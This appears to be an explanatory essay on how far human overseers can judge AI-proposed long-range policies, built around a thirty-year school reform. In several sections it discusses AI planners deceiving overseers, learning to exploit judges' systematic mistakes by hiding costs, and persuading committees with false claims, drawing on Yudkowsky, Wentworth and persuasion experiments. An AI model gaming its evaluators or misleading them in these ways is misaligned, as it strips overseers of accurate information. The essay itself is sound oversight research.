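# Human foresight about the long-run effects of complex policies as a limit on AI oversight

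## What an overseer has to foresee

In human oversight of AI, a person or body, the overseer, approves, rejects or scores what an AI system proposes or does. This is fairly simple when results show up at once, as with code that runs or crashes, but harder when the effects take decades. Suppose an AI system draws up a thirty-year plan for a country's schools. Children would start formal lessons a year later than they do now, money would move from universities to apprenticeships, and a lottery would replace the entrance exam for selective schools. A committee must accept the plan or keep the present policy.

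The committee needs to know what the plan will do and what would happen without it, because the birth rate, the job market and the schools will change over thirty years whatever the committee decides. It also needs to know how people will value the result, because the plan's merit depends on what people care about as well as on facts. For example, a country might end up with more skilled electricians and fewer historians, and people might welcome or regret that.

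Part of that last question is an ordinary forecast. Someone could predict now whether most parents will be glad of the change in thirty years, and a survey could settle it then. Whether they would be right to be glad, and whether that question has a definite answer, are problems for moral philosophy. Forecasting is equally difficult however philosophers resolve them, because even a committee that agreed completely about what schools are for would still have to work out which policy would achieve that purpose.

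### Forecasts and how to score them

If the committee votes on the plan today, before anyone knows its results, it makes a foresight judgement. If it votes again in thirty years, after seeing the results, it makes a hindsight judgement. A verdict on simulated results also counts as hindsight, for instance if someone runs the plan through a detailed model of the country and shows the committee the outcome. Judging in hindsight is easier, but the committee may still not know which changes the plan caused. If youth unemployment has halved by the end of the plan, the plan may have had nothing to do with it.

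The gap exists because a forecast can be about either a state or an impact. The economist David Rhys Bernard explains the distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a research proposal on the funding site Manifund. A state forecast predicts what the world will be like at some date, such as the youth unemployment rate in 2050. An impact forecast predicts the difference an action makes, such as that rate with the plan minus the rate without it. As Bernard points out, most research on forecasting deals with states, while anyone choosing between policies needs forecasts of impacts. No one can observe an impact directly, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens.

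A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning a programme at random. If a ministry picks 200 schools at random and starts lessons later only in those schools, they differ from the rest only by chance at the outset. The ministry can then attribute any later difference, beyond what chance would produce, to the later start. Researchers call this difference a treatment effect and often state it in standard deviations, a measure of how widely an outcome varies from person to person. If test scores have a standard deviation of 100 points and pupils in the chosen schools end up 10 points ahead, the treatment effect is 0.1. Such a trial can test part of the school plan but not the whole, because there is no second copy of the country to serve as a comparison.

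A forecast's horizon is the time between the forecast and the outcome it concerns. To study long horizons without a long wait, Bernard took seven trials that were already well under way. He showed forecasters the early results, typically from about two years in, and asked them to predict the unpublished results at five to ten years. A forecast of a year-ten result then has a horizon of about eight years but can be checked within months.

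Nobody can score a forecast that is too vague. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more, but found many too imprecise for anyone to say whether they had come true. "The plan will strengthen vocational education" could be scored if it were restated as, for example, "There is a 70% chance that at least a third of school-leavers will enter an apprenticeship in 2040."

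The usual way to score such a statement is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts, with lower scores being better. If the apprenticeship target is met, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and if it is missed, the forecast scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The meteorologist Glenn Brier (1950) wanted a score with this property in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, because weather forecasters of the time could improve their marks under some scoring systems by forecasting something other than what they expected.

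Brier illustrated his score with ten forecasts of rain. On the modern scale, which is half as long as his, the forecaster scored about 0.10. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.21. That 30% is a base rate, the frequency with which events of a given kind happen, and it is the natural standard to beat. For the school committee, the base rate might be the share of earlier national reforms that met their own targets.

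A forecaster can also go wrong by being too sure. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so about 80% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 80% likely will happen. In a series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Forecasts of sizes can be tested in the same way. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tests AI forecasts of trial results and finds that their 80% ranges contain the actual result about 80% of the time. But good calibration is not enough for choosing between reforms. A committee could be perfectly calibrated by giving every reform the same base-rate chance of success, and those forecasts would not help it decide which reform to pick.

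### Why plans have effects that nobody foresaw

In his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", the American sociologist Robert K. Merton named five reasons why deliberate action so often has results that no one intended. All five could affect the school plan. The first is ignorance, since the committee does not know which trades will exist in thirty years. The second is error, which for Merton includes repeating what worked before when conditions have changed. The third is the pull of immediate interests, as when a minister who wants good news before an election gives little thought to the 2040s. The fourth is basic values. People who believe a lottery is the only fair way to give out school places may adopt it without considering the consequences, which may in time change the values themselves. The fifth is the self-defeating prophecy. If the committee's experts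 predict a shortage of engineers, teenagers may read about it and enrol in engineering, which prevents the shortage.

These causes call for different remedies. A more capable planner, human or machine, should reduce ignorance and error through better knowledge and analysis. But a minister who does not want to look past the election will ignore even a good forecast. And even an excellent forecaster can make a self-defeating prophecy by leaving out how people will respond to the forecast. Merton thought the evidence justified no general verdict for or against planning.

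People change their behaviour in response to policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas used this fact to criticise the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. Such a model consists of equations fitted to past behaviour, such as how much households spend out of their income or how much firms invest at a given tax rate. The equations summarise decisions that people made as best they could in their circumstances. The best decision depends on what people expect, and a change of policy changes what they expect. After the change, the old equations no longer describe how people will act.

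The most important example at the time was inflation. Past data seemed to show that a country could raise output by accepting higher inflation. In Lucas's account, this pattern arises because a seller who sees the price of his goods rise cannot tell at once whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising. He partly attributes the rise to demand and produces more. Once everyone expects the higher inflation, sellers stop making this mistake and the extra output disappears. The relationship would therefore be stable in the old data but would disappear when a government tried to exploit it.

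Lucas also worked out how large the error could be. An investment tax credit gives firms back part of the price of new equipment. The standard estimates of its effect, by the economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated the credit as permanent. But governments used such credits to fight recessions, and a firm that expects the credit to lapse has a strong reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if a credit was off for five years on average and then on for one, turning it on would raise the stock of equipment that firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that comes and goes almost every year, the figure was about 7. He expected more realistic delays in investment to reduce the 4.5 somewhat.

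In the school example, the committee might have excellent data on how much private tutoring families buy and how well tutored children do, but those data were collected under an entrance exam. A lottery would remove much of the reason for tutoring, and parents with money to spend will look for some other advantage, perhaps a private school or a house in another district. The data cannot directly show which they would choose. A forecaster with a superb record of predicting the next year's exam results could be badly wrong about the lottery, because that record was earned under the old rules. Lucas argued more generally that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting have nothing to do with its value for evaluating policy.

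Lucas saw some hope of predicting how people will adapt to a policy if the government announces a rule openly and sticks to it, because people and forecasters then expect the same thing. He saw no such hope for a run of improvised decisions. On this view, the committee can foresee more about a plan with published, stable rules than about one that a ministry will revise each year behind closed doors. However, governments also make choices for reasons, and a public that understands those reasons will have partly expected a new rule before anyone announces it. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, accepts that Lucas's own strategy is open to his critique on such grounds, and proposes to model the policymaker's choices along with everyone else's. Keynesian economists doubted that people's adaptation to policy explained much of the inflation and unemployment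 of the 1970s. I think most economists on either side would grant that the logic of the critique is sound, but it doesn't determine how much people will change their behaviour in any given case.

### A model of choosing between two plans

A simple model can illustrate how much imperfect foresight matters when a committee chooses between two plans, one of which may be to keep the present policy. Let D be the true difference in value between the plans, and let E be the committee's estimate of that difference. Suppose that, over many such decisions, D and E both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero, so that neither plan is favored in advance. Let r be the correlation between D and E, which is 1 if the estimate tracks the truth perfectly and 0 if the two are unrelated.

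The committee picks whichever plan E favours, and it picks the better one when E and D have the same sign. The chance that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/2π, a classical result that *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) gives as Sheppard's formula. The chance that both are negative is the same, by symmetry. Adding the two gives the probability of a correct choice:

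1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

In *CL* (2015), the statistics teacher Karl Wuensch illustrates the formula with heights. Fathers' and sons' heights correlate at about 0.4, so if Joe is taller than Sam, Joe's son has a 63% chance of being taller than Sam's.

The table uses three values of r to show the range for the committee. The second column assumes the estimate is the truth plus unrelated error, and gives the typical size of that error as a multiple of the typical true difference between plans. The last column gives the committee's average gain over tossing a coin as a share of a perfect judge's gain, which in this model equals r.

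| Correlation r | Size of error | Picks the better plan | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 86% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 56% | 20% |

Even a very good judge, at 0.9, picks the worse plan about one time in seven. Those mistakes fall mostly on close calls, where the plans differ little in value, so the share of the gain stays high. A judge at 0.2 still does better than a coin, and over hundreds of small decisions that edge would add up to a worthwhile gain. But a thirty-year school plan is one large decision, and this judge has a 44% chance of choosing the worse option. Even when the estimated difference is unusually large, two standard deviations from zero, the judge at 0.2 is right only 66% of the time, against 88% for a judge at 0.5.

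The model favours the committee by assuming that the estimates are not biased towards either option. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) found that forecasters overestimate the effects of programmes on average, although their average forecast is quite informative. If a committee overrates two new plans equally, the errors cancel and its choice between them is unaffected. But when it compares a new plan with leaving things as they are, it overrates only the new plan, so it will approve some plans that it should have turned down.

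The limit on foresight is therefore a matter of degree. The value of r may vary with the kind of plan and the judge, but there is no horizon at which judgement stops working. The model also does not depend on who wrote the plan. If the education ministry's own staff had drafted the same thirty-year reform, the committee would have faced the same odds.

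## The view that people cannot judge such plans by their consequences

Some researchers expect the committee's odds to become much worse if a far more capable AI wrote the plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on AI risk, made the best-known case for this view in a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin*. The essay is mainly about an AI that pursues its own goals and kills everyone, so Yudkowsky had in mind outputs more dangerous than school reforms, such as designs for microscopic machines. But part of his argument is about checking an AI's output, and that part applies to any plan with far-reaching effects.

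In the version of the argument published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, Yudkowsky says that an AI better than people in some field will search through options they would never think of, so they cannot check them all. Its outputs also take effect through a world that people only partly understand, so nobody can tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. And if a plan achieves something that people could not have achieved without the AI, it must rely on some fact they did not know, so they cannot work out all its results from what they do know. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI whose actions people can fully understand in advance must be much weaker than they are in that field.

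In his example, someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody then knew. A school plan might also rely on a pattern in how children learn from one another that no researcher has yet found. The committee could read every page and still not know why the plan would work, or what else it would do.

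### Harm that the planner never considers

Yudkowsky's AI may set out to deceive its overseers, but AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that oversight can fail without deception. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (johnswentworth, 2022), he points out that overseers who could read an AI's every thought would still miss any harm the AI never thought about. His example is the Hawaii chaff flower, which went extinct because people were building things where it grew, probably without thinking about it at all. An overseer who read the builders' minds would have found no plan to destroy the flower, and would have had to predict its extinction unaided.

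Under the school plan, lessons would start later, so some grandparents might give up work to look after children, and hospitals might lose experienced nurses as a result. If the AI considered only education, the committee would find nothing about hospitals in the AI's reasoning.

In the comments on Wentworth's post, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research suggested asking the AI whether people would be happy with the outcome of its plan. He argued that a capable AI would often know, so a wrong answer would probably be deliberate, and that deception is therefore the greater danger. Wentworth replied that organisations may not bother to ask. He also doubted that anyone knew how to train an AI to answer from its own picture of the world rather than produce the words that usually follow such a question. People also do not know which questions matter. For example, asking only whether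 people will be happy misses effects that those people would mind if they noticed them, but never will notice.

Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* illustrates the last point. Someone asks a future chatbot to design a cheap fusion generator that can be built in a garage. The design works and spreads around the world before people discover that the generator is easy to turn into a bomb. The chatbot would have warned of this if anyone had asked. Chatbots now often mention risks that nobody asked about, so the person might well get the warning today. But such warnings cover only harms that the AI has thought of, so the committee would still depend on the AI to think of hospitals.

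### Why approval may carry little information

The first argument against relying on the committee's approval is that people already fail to foresee the effects of ordinary policies and products. Merton and Lucas explained why this happens with policies. For products, Wentworth gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. The damage appeared only after decades of large-scale use, so a laboratory test could not have revealed it.

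A more capable planner is also likely to propose plans less like those people have tried. Yudkowsky mentions AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself, without studying human games. People could soon see how good its moves were, because a game of Go has a winner within hours. The committee could not learn so quickly whether an equally unfamiliar thirty-year plan was good. It would have no base rate for such plans and no record of its own past verdicts on them, so it could not check how well calibrated it was.

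Approval by such a committee would then be weak evidence that a plan is safe. Suppose that a fifth of an AI's plans would do serious harm, and that the committee rejects 30% of the harmful plans and 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 plans, it approves 14 harmful ones and 64 harmless ones, so about 18% of the approved plans would do serious harm, compared with 20% of all the plans. If the committee instead rejected 95% of the harmful plans and 5% of the harmless ones, only about 1% of the approved plans would do serious harm.

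This argument is weakest where it infers that a new plan has no record to judge it by. A plan that is new as a whole can consist of parts that people have tried. Several countries already start formal lessons at seven, and some cities use lotteries to allocate school places. The committee therefore has some evidence, though it lacks evidence on the combination and on effects after thirty years. Yudkowsky also assumes that the AI can foresee much that people cannot, which other researchers dispute.

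### Picking the best-looking of a thousand plans

So far the committee has judged one plan at a time. A capable AI could draft a thousand school plans, score them all by the committee's standards and submit only the one with the highest score. Errors in the scores then matter more, because a plan can get the highest score by being overrated as well as by being good.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect some disappointment, even if none of the estimates is biased. In a simple example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

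Suppose the true values of the thousand plans follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and each score adds an independent error with the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a formula that puts the largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean on average. The highest-scoring plan therefore scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to a high score on average, so the plan's true value is about 2.3.

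The chosen plan is worth half of what the committee expected, but it is still better than about 99% of the candidates. A perfect judge would have found one worth 3.24. If r is again the correlation between estimate and truth, the winner scores 3.24/r and is worth 3.24r. In this example r is 0.71. The table also covers a much poorer judge, with an r of 0.2, and other numbers of plans.

| Plans to choose from | Winner's score, r = 0.71 | Its true value | Winner's score, r = 0.2 | Its true value |
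|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 16.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 24.3 | 1.0 |

A longer list of candidates increases the disappointment, but it also increases the average value of the chosen plan. A committee that knows r can correct for the disappointment by multiplying the winner's score by r², which halves it when r is 0.71. It should do so before comparing the plan with the present policy, which may be far better than the average candidate. If the present policy is worth 3 on this scale, a plan that scores 4.6 looks like a large improvement but would on average be worth only 2.3.

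Selection can harm a committee that makes this correction only if the errors are of a different kind, such as heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are not very rare. For example, most estimates might be slightly wrong while one in a thousand is wildly wrong because of a bad assumption. An extremely high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for errors that are independent of true values and have much heavier tails. As the score needed for acceptance rises, the expected value of the accepted options falls back to the average for all options. With light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, the expected value keeps rising, provided that true values have no upper limit.

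In the heavy-tailed case, selection does no better or worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the strong form, pursuing the measure too hard does damage. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true values. Heavy-tailed errors can then produce the strong form, while light-tailed errors remain benign.

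Kwa and colleagues also examined two models that rate chatbot answers and found that the ratings looked mostly light-tailed. This is mildly reassuring about chatbot training, but it is weak evidence about thirty-year plans, where one wrong assumption can dominate the estimate.

The planner can also shape the errors, which is a more serious danger. Yudkowsky points out that human judges make systematic, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns exactly what they approve will learn the mistakes too. If the committee examines costs only up to 2040, a search for cheap-looking plans will favour plans that defer costs to 2041, even if the AI is not trying to mislead anyone. Wentworth describes a similar problem at a software company, where a manager pays developers to reduce the number of error messages and they do so by letting the software fail silently. Discounting the scores does not solve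 this problem, because the plans with the highest scores may have the largest hidden costs, and searching harder may lead the AI to choose a worse plan.

### Influence on what the overseer expects

An AI can also change what the committee expects from a plan by arguing for it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI persuasion in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes.

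Relative to the control group, AI moved opinion by about 13 points. Ordinary participants who acted as persuaders moved it by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This group reached 9.7 points, still 4.1 behind the AI. The share of opponents who changed sides may be the most relevant figure for a committee that votes yes or no. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

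The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gave. It wrote almost 300 words per reply within a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

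In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, more than three times the 7 pence that professional canvassers raised it by. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect.

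These participants were members of the public answering online surveys. A real committee would have more time, expert staff and perhaps someone paid to argue the other side. Knowledge of the issue reduced the AI's lead over human persuaders, but only from 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little to 5.4 among those who knew more. It is not a mistake to change one's mind in response to sound arguments, but false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is worrying for oversight.

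The experiments also suggest precautions a committee could take, such as limiting the length of the AI's case and waiting several months before voting, although members would then have less information and might forget good arguments along with bad ones. These precautions would not remove the incentive to persuade, because an AI trained on foresight judgements is rewarded for raising expectations, whether or not those expectations are met. Some researchers have therefore tried collecting people's judgements only after they have seen simulated results.

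### Rejecting plans that nobody can explain

A committee needs to understand only the plans it approves, so it could reject any plan that the AI cannot explain. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of language models on human feedback, gave a reason to expect this to work in his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He argued that checking a solution is much easier than producing one in almost every field of research and development. People may therefore be able to recognise a good plan that they could not have devised.

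Wentworth disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He expects most of the goods in his house to have flaws that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He did not know to look for them, so the manufacturers had little reason to fix them. One reader answered that a reviewer can reject unclear work or ask for an explanation, so the risk lies in work that the reviewer wrongly feels sure about, which the reader thought was rare with good reviewers. Neither man's examples show whether people can judge a thirty-year plan by its consequences. Engineers can usually test a product, and a buyer can at least use it, but the committee will wait decades for most of its evidence.

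An explanation also helps only if the committee can check it. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder out of dung, coal and sulphur. One AI adviser warns the lord that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the enemy is performing a ceremony that lets people see distant places. Both can argue at length, and the lord knows too little to tell which is right. Trying the recipe himself would mean mixing explosives on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. The rule would therefore also have to exclude every plan whose explanation the committee cannot check, however convincing the explanation sounds.

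Yudkowsky answers that this gives up the plans for which people need a more capable AI. He compares an AI that is safe only because it is weak to a sponge, which is also very safe. He adds that one developer's restraint does not stop a less careful competitor from using a stronger system. This matters a great deal if the AI's task is to prevent a catastrophe that someone else might cause. A school committee has less to lose because it can keep a policy it knows, although that policy will also have long-run effects nobody has foreseen.

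The selection example can show when the strict rule leads to a better choice. Suppose the committee can check only 10 of the 1,000 plans, but judges those ten with r at 0.9. The plan it picks is then worth about 1.4 on average. If it could judge all 1,000 with r at 0.71, its pick would be worth 2.3, so following the rule would lose about 0.9. If r for the full set were only 0.2, its pick would be worth 0.6, and the rule would more than double that. The two approaches do equally well when r for the full set is about 0.43. This assumes that the ten plans are typical of the thousand and that the AI does not shape the errors. If the AI does shape them, the strict rule becomes more attractive, because drawbacks are easier to hide in a plan that nobody can check.

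## The view that AI cannot see far ahead either

Yudkowsky objects that people who reject every unexplained plan would lose the plans for which they need a capable AI. They would lose little, however, if even a very capable planner gained almost nothing from elaborate long-range strategies, as the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022).

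Barak and Edelman accept that AI will outdo people in many fields, including software engineering and parts of science. Others can judge work in those fields on its merits, as engineers can test a bridge design before anyone builds it. But nobody can assess a strategy for a company or a country with confidence until someone has carried it out. Barak and Edelman expect AI to have a much smaller lead in strategy, because long horizons and large numbers of people make the results hard for anyone to predict. They argue that the best forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, until they are no better than a simple rule, such as assuming the historical average.

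Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A human chief executive runs one with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs all of the other. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the executive can follow that reasoning and then check the market share. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy like a chess program's queen sacrifice, which only an enormous tree of moves and countermoves can justify. The firm would have to follow the strategy on trust for years before it paid off. They see little or no evidence that such strategies would work outside games. If they are right, the school committee could safely turn down a plan that would make schools worse for twenty years and is supposed to make up for all of it in the last ten.

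Their evidence about people is weaker. On Swedish army entrance tests, doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average man, heads of large firms 0.85 and mayors 0.6. Barak and Edelman infer that raw intelligence matters less in jobs with long horizons. But a mayor also needs other talents, such as charm, and the figures do not show whether cleverer mayors govern better. Edelman later conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay.

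### How noise shrinks an AI's lead

The earlier model of choosing between two plans can show what the argument implies. Suppose the true difference between the plans is the sum of a part that an ideal forecaster could foresee today and a part that nobody could. The unforeseeable part sets a maximum for r, the correlation between estimate and truth. Suppose also that the committee's estimate has a correlation of 0.5 with the foreseeable part, and the AI's estimate 0.9. Each judge's r is then that correlation multiplied by the maximum.

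| Ceiling on r | Committee picks the better plan | AI picks the better plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 56% |

The AI's lead falls from 19 percentage points to about 3, much as Barak and Edelman expect. However, the average gain from choosing is proportional to r, so the AI still gains 1.8 times as much as the committee in every row. Noise makes the AI's extra skill less valuable, but the two judges would be equally skilled only if the part that remains foreseeable were easy enough for people to see.

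AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) disputes that step because finding the right rules and knowing when to apply them can be difficult, even when simple rules are the best anyone can do. The page concludes that Barak and Edelman give reasons to expect a smaller gap in skill than one might think, but not one close to zero. Neither side's reasoning can replace measuring how well AI forecasts in practice.

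### How fast errors grow

Chaos theory gives the argument its most precise form. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the present grows exponentially. If the error starts at e₀, then after time t it is about e₀ × exp(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. A forecast is useful until its error reaches the largest size the user can tolerate. Solving for that time gives the usable horizon:

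(1/λ) × ln(tolerable error / initial error)

Because of the logarithm, better data helps only a little. If errors double every fixed period, halving the initial error extends the forecast by one period. Data a thousand times better extends it by only about ten, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Errors grow faster in pinball, where uncertainty about the ball's position increases about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Someone who knew that position to the width of an atom would still lose track of the ball after about a dozen bounces. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson conclude that even unlimited intelligence would face a low ceiling on some predictions. Their standard example is the weather, where detailed simulations do worse than historical averages beyond about ten days.

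But ten doubling periods can be a long time. If errors about a country's job market doubled every three years, ten more periods would cover the whole school plan. The formula supports Barak and Edelman only if errors grow quickly compared with the horizon, and nobody has a reliable value of λ for a school system. Data a thousand times better may also be impossible to collect, because a survey's sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people surveyed. A ministry that now surveys 1,000 people would need to survey a billion.

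The mathematics of chaos applies only partly to societies. Barak and Edelman do not claim that real-life systems meet the formal definition of chaos, although they consider sensitivity to small differences crucial. AI Impacts thinks that markets probably contain some chaos, but that this is hard to prove. Traders also act on the patterns they find, which can make the patterns disappear. This resembles Lucas's problem more than the weather forecaster's. Many social errors shrink instead of growing, as when a district that has hired too few teachers hires more the next year. Other surprises come from new events. If independent shocks hit the job market every year and add up, the forecast error grows with the square root of time. That is much slower than exponential growth, but better data about the present would not reduce this error.

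Averages can also be predictable when details are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day in July 2050, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January. The same may be true of people. AI Impacts reports that chaos in neurons typically makes their exact activity unpredictable within a second, and suggests that this could make people harder to manipulate. But the AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments moved average opinion by about 13 points without needing to predict anyone's exact thoughts. The school committee also mostly needs to predict averages, such as the youth unemployment rate. However, Heninger and Johnson warn that in some chaotic systems averages shift unpredictably too.

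### Steering without predicting

The most important reply to these arguments is that a planner can often control what it cannot predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from another, whose swing can be chaotic. Vibrating it fast enough holds it upright, which makes its position easy to predict. Skilled pinball players do something similar when they catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them. The essay also argues that if unpredictable systems made effective planning impossible, people could not plan effectively either, yet they do.

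Steering also has limits. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for instance by seeding clouds, but would have to adjust their efforts daily as new uncertainty built up. In the comments on Heninger and Johnson's essay, one reader argued that sensitive systems are especially steerable because a tiny push in the right place can have a large effect. Another replied that this requires continual intervention, and that others who respond faster can cancel a small push. For example, a minister trying to steer the school system may face parents, unions and universities who are also trying to steer it.

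This makes the AI's role after approval very important. An AI that only writes the school plan has to rely on foresight. If it also sets the apprenticeship budget every year, it can correct its mistakes and pursue a distant goal without having predicted the path. A strict limit on foresight is therefore weak evidence of how much influence such an AI would have. The committee also cannot judge the plan by predicting the effects of its text, because much will depend on the AI's later decisions.

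Small advantages can also add up. In the last row of the table, the AI picks the better option 56% of the time and the committee 53%. If each made 1,000 separate decisions with independent errors, the AI would make more good choices than the committee about 87% of the time. Barak and Edelman answer that people will have short-range AI tools of their own, so the relevant contest is between a long-range AI and people using those tools. This is a good answer if the tools are reliable and serve their users' interests. But if they share the faults of the AI they are meant to check, people may be no better protected than before.

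### Whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

Philosophers debated a similar limit long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore wrote that "our causal knowledge is utterly insufficient" to tell how the effects of two actions will differ, except over a fairly short time. He observed that people generally think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good within a few years, months or days. Moore suggested that this might be enough, because the effects of a single action seem to fade into trifling changes as other causes take over.

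James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that many effects do not fade. Almost anything that changes when people meet can change which children they conceive, and those children will have descendants. In Lenman's example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who is a distant ancestor of Hitler. If ordinary acts have consequences on that scale, the foreseeable ones are a tiny part of the total. Lenman took this as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences.

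A natural answer is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out in expectation. Sparing the woman might lead to a tyrant or equally to someone who stops one, and so might killing her. With no reason to favour one possibility, the agent can ignore them all and judge by the foreseeable effects. Lenman doubted that ignorance justifies treating the possibilities as equally likely. Even if it did, he thought, the foreseeable effects would give only a very weak reason to act when so much else was at stake.

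Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), argued that the answer works only in some cases. It works when there is no more reason to expect one outcome than its opposite, which Greaves called simple cluelessness. The school plan will change which teenagers sit together, and so who marries whom, but nobody has any reason to think that the new couples will have better or worse descendants than the couples who would have formed otherwise. The answer fails in complex cluelessness, where there are reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. A later school start would make childcare more expensive, which might lower the birth rate, while apprenticeships would let young people earn sooner and perhaps start families earlier. People also disagree about whether a larger population would be good. The committee cannot assume that these effects cancel merely because it does not know which is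 larger.

### How long a difference lasts

Moore suggested that effects fade, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney modeled how quickly they do so in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020). Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. Tarsney asks whether the importance of that future grows faster than people's ability to influence it in predictable ways shrinks.

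In the simplest version, an action raises the probability of some good state by p, and that state is worth v a year. The difference lasts until an event makes the original action irrelevant. For the school plan, a later government might repeal the reform, or it might have introduced the same reform anyway. If such events occur at a constant rate k a year, the chance that the action still matters after t years is exp(−kt). Adding up the value over an unlimited future gives:

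expected value = p × v / k

The table applies this to a reform that is certain to take effect and yields one unit of benefit for each year it makes a difference.

| Rate of such events per year | Expected total benefit | Share arriving after year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 0.2% |
| 5% | 20 | 22% |
| 1% | 100 | 74% |

The committee can almost ignore the distant future if reforms usually lose their effect within a few years, but if they tend to last a century, most of the benefit or harm will arrive after the thirty years it has examined. Even if the committee cannot describe the world of 2070, it may be able to estimate k from how long earlier school reforms lasted.

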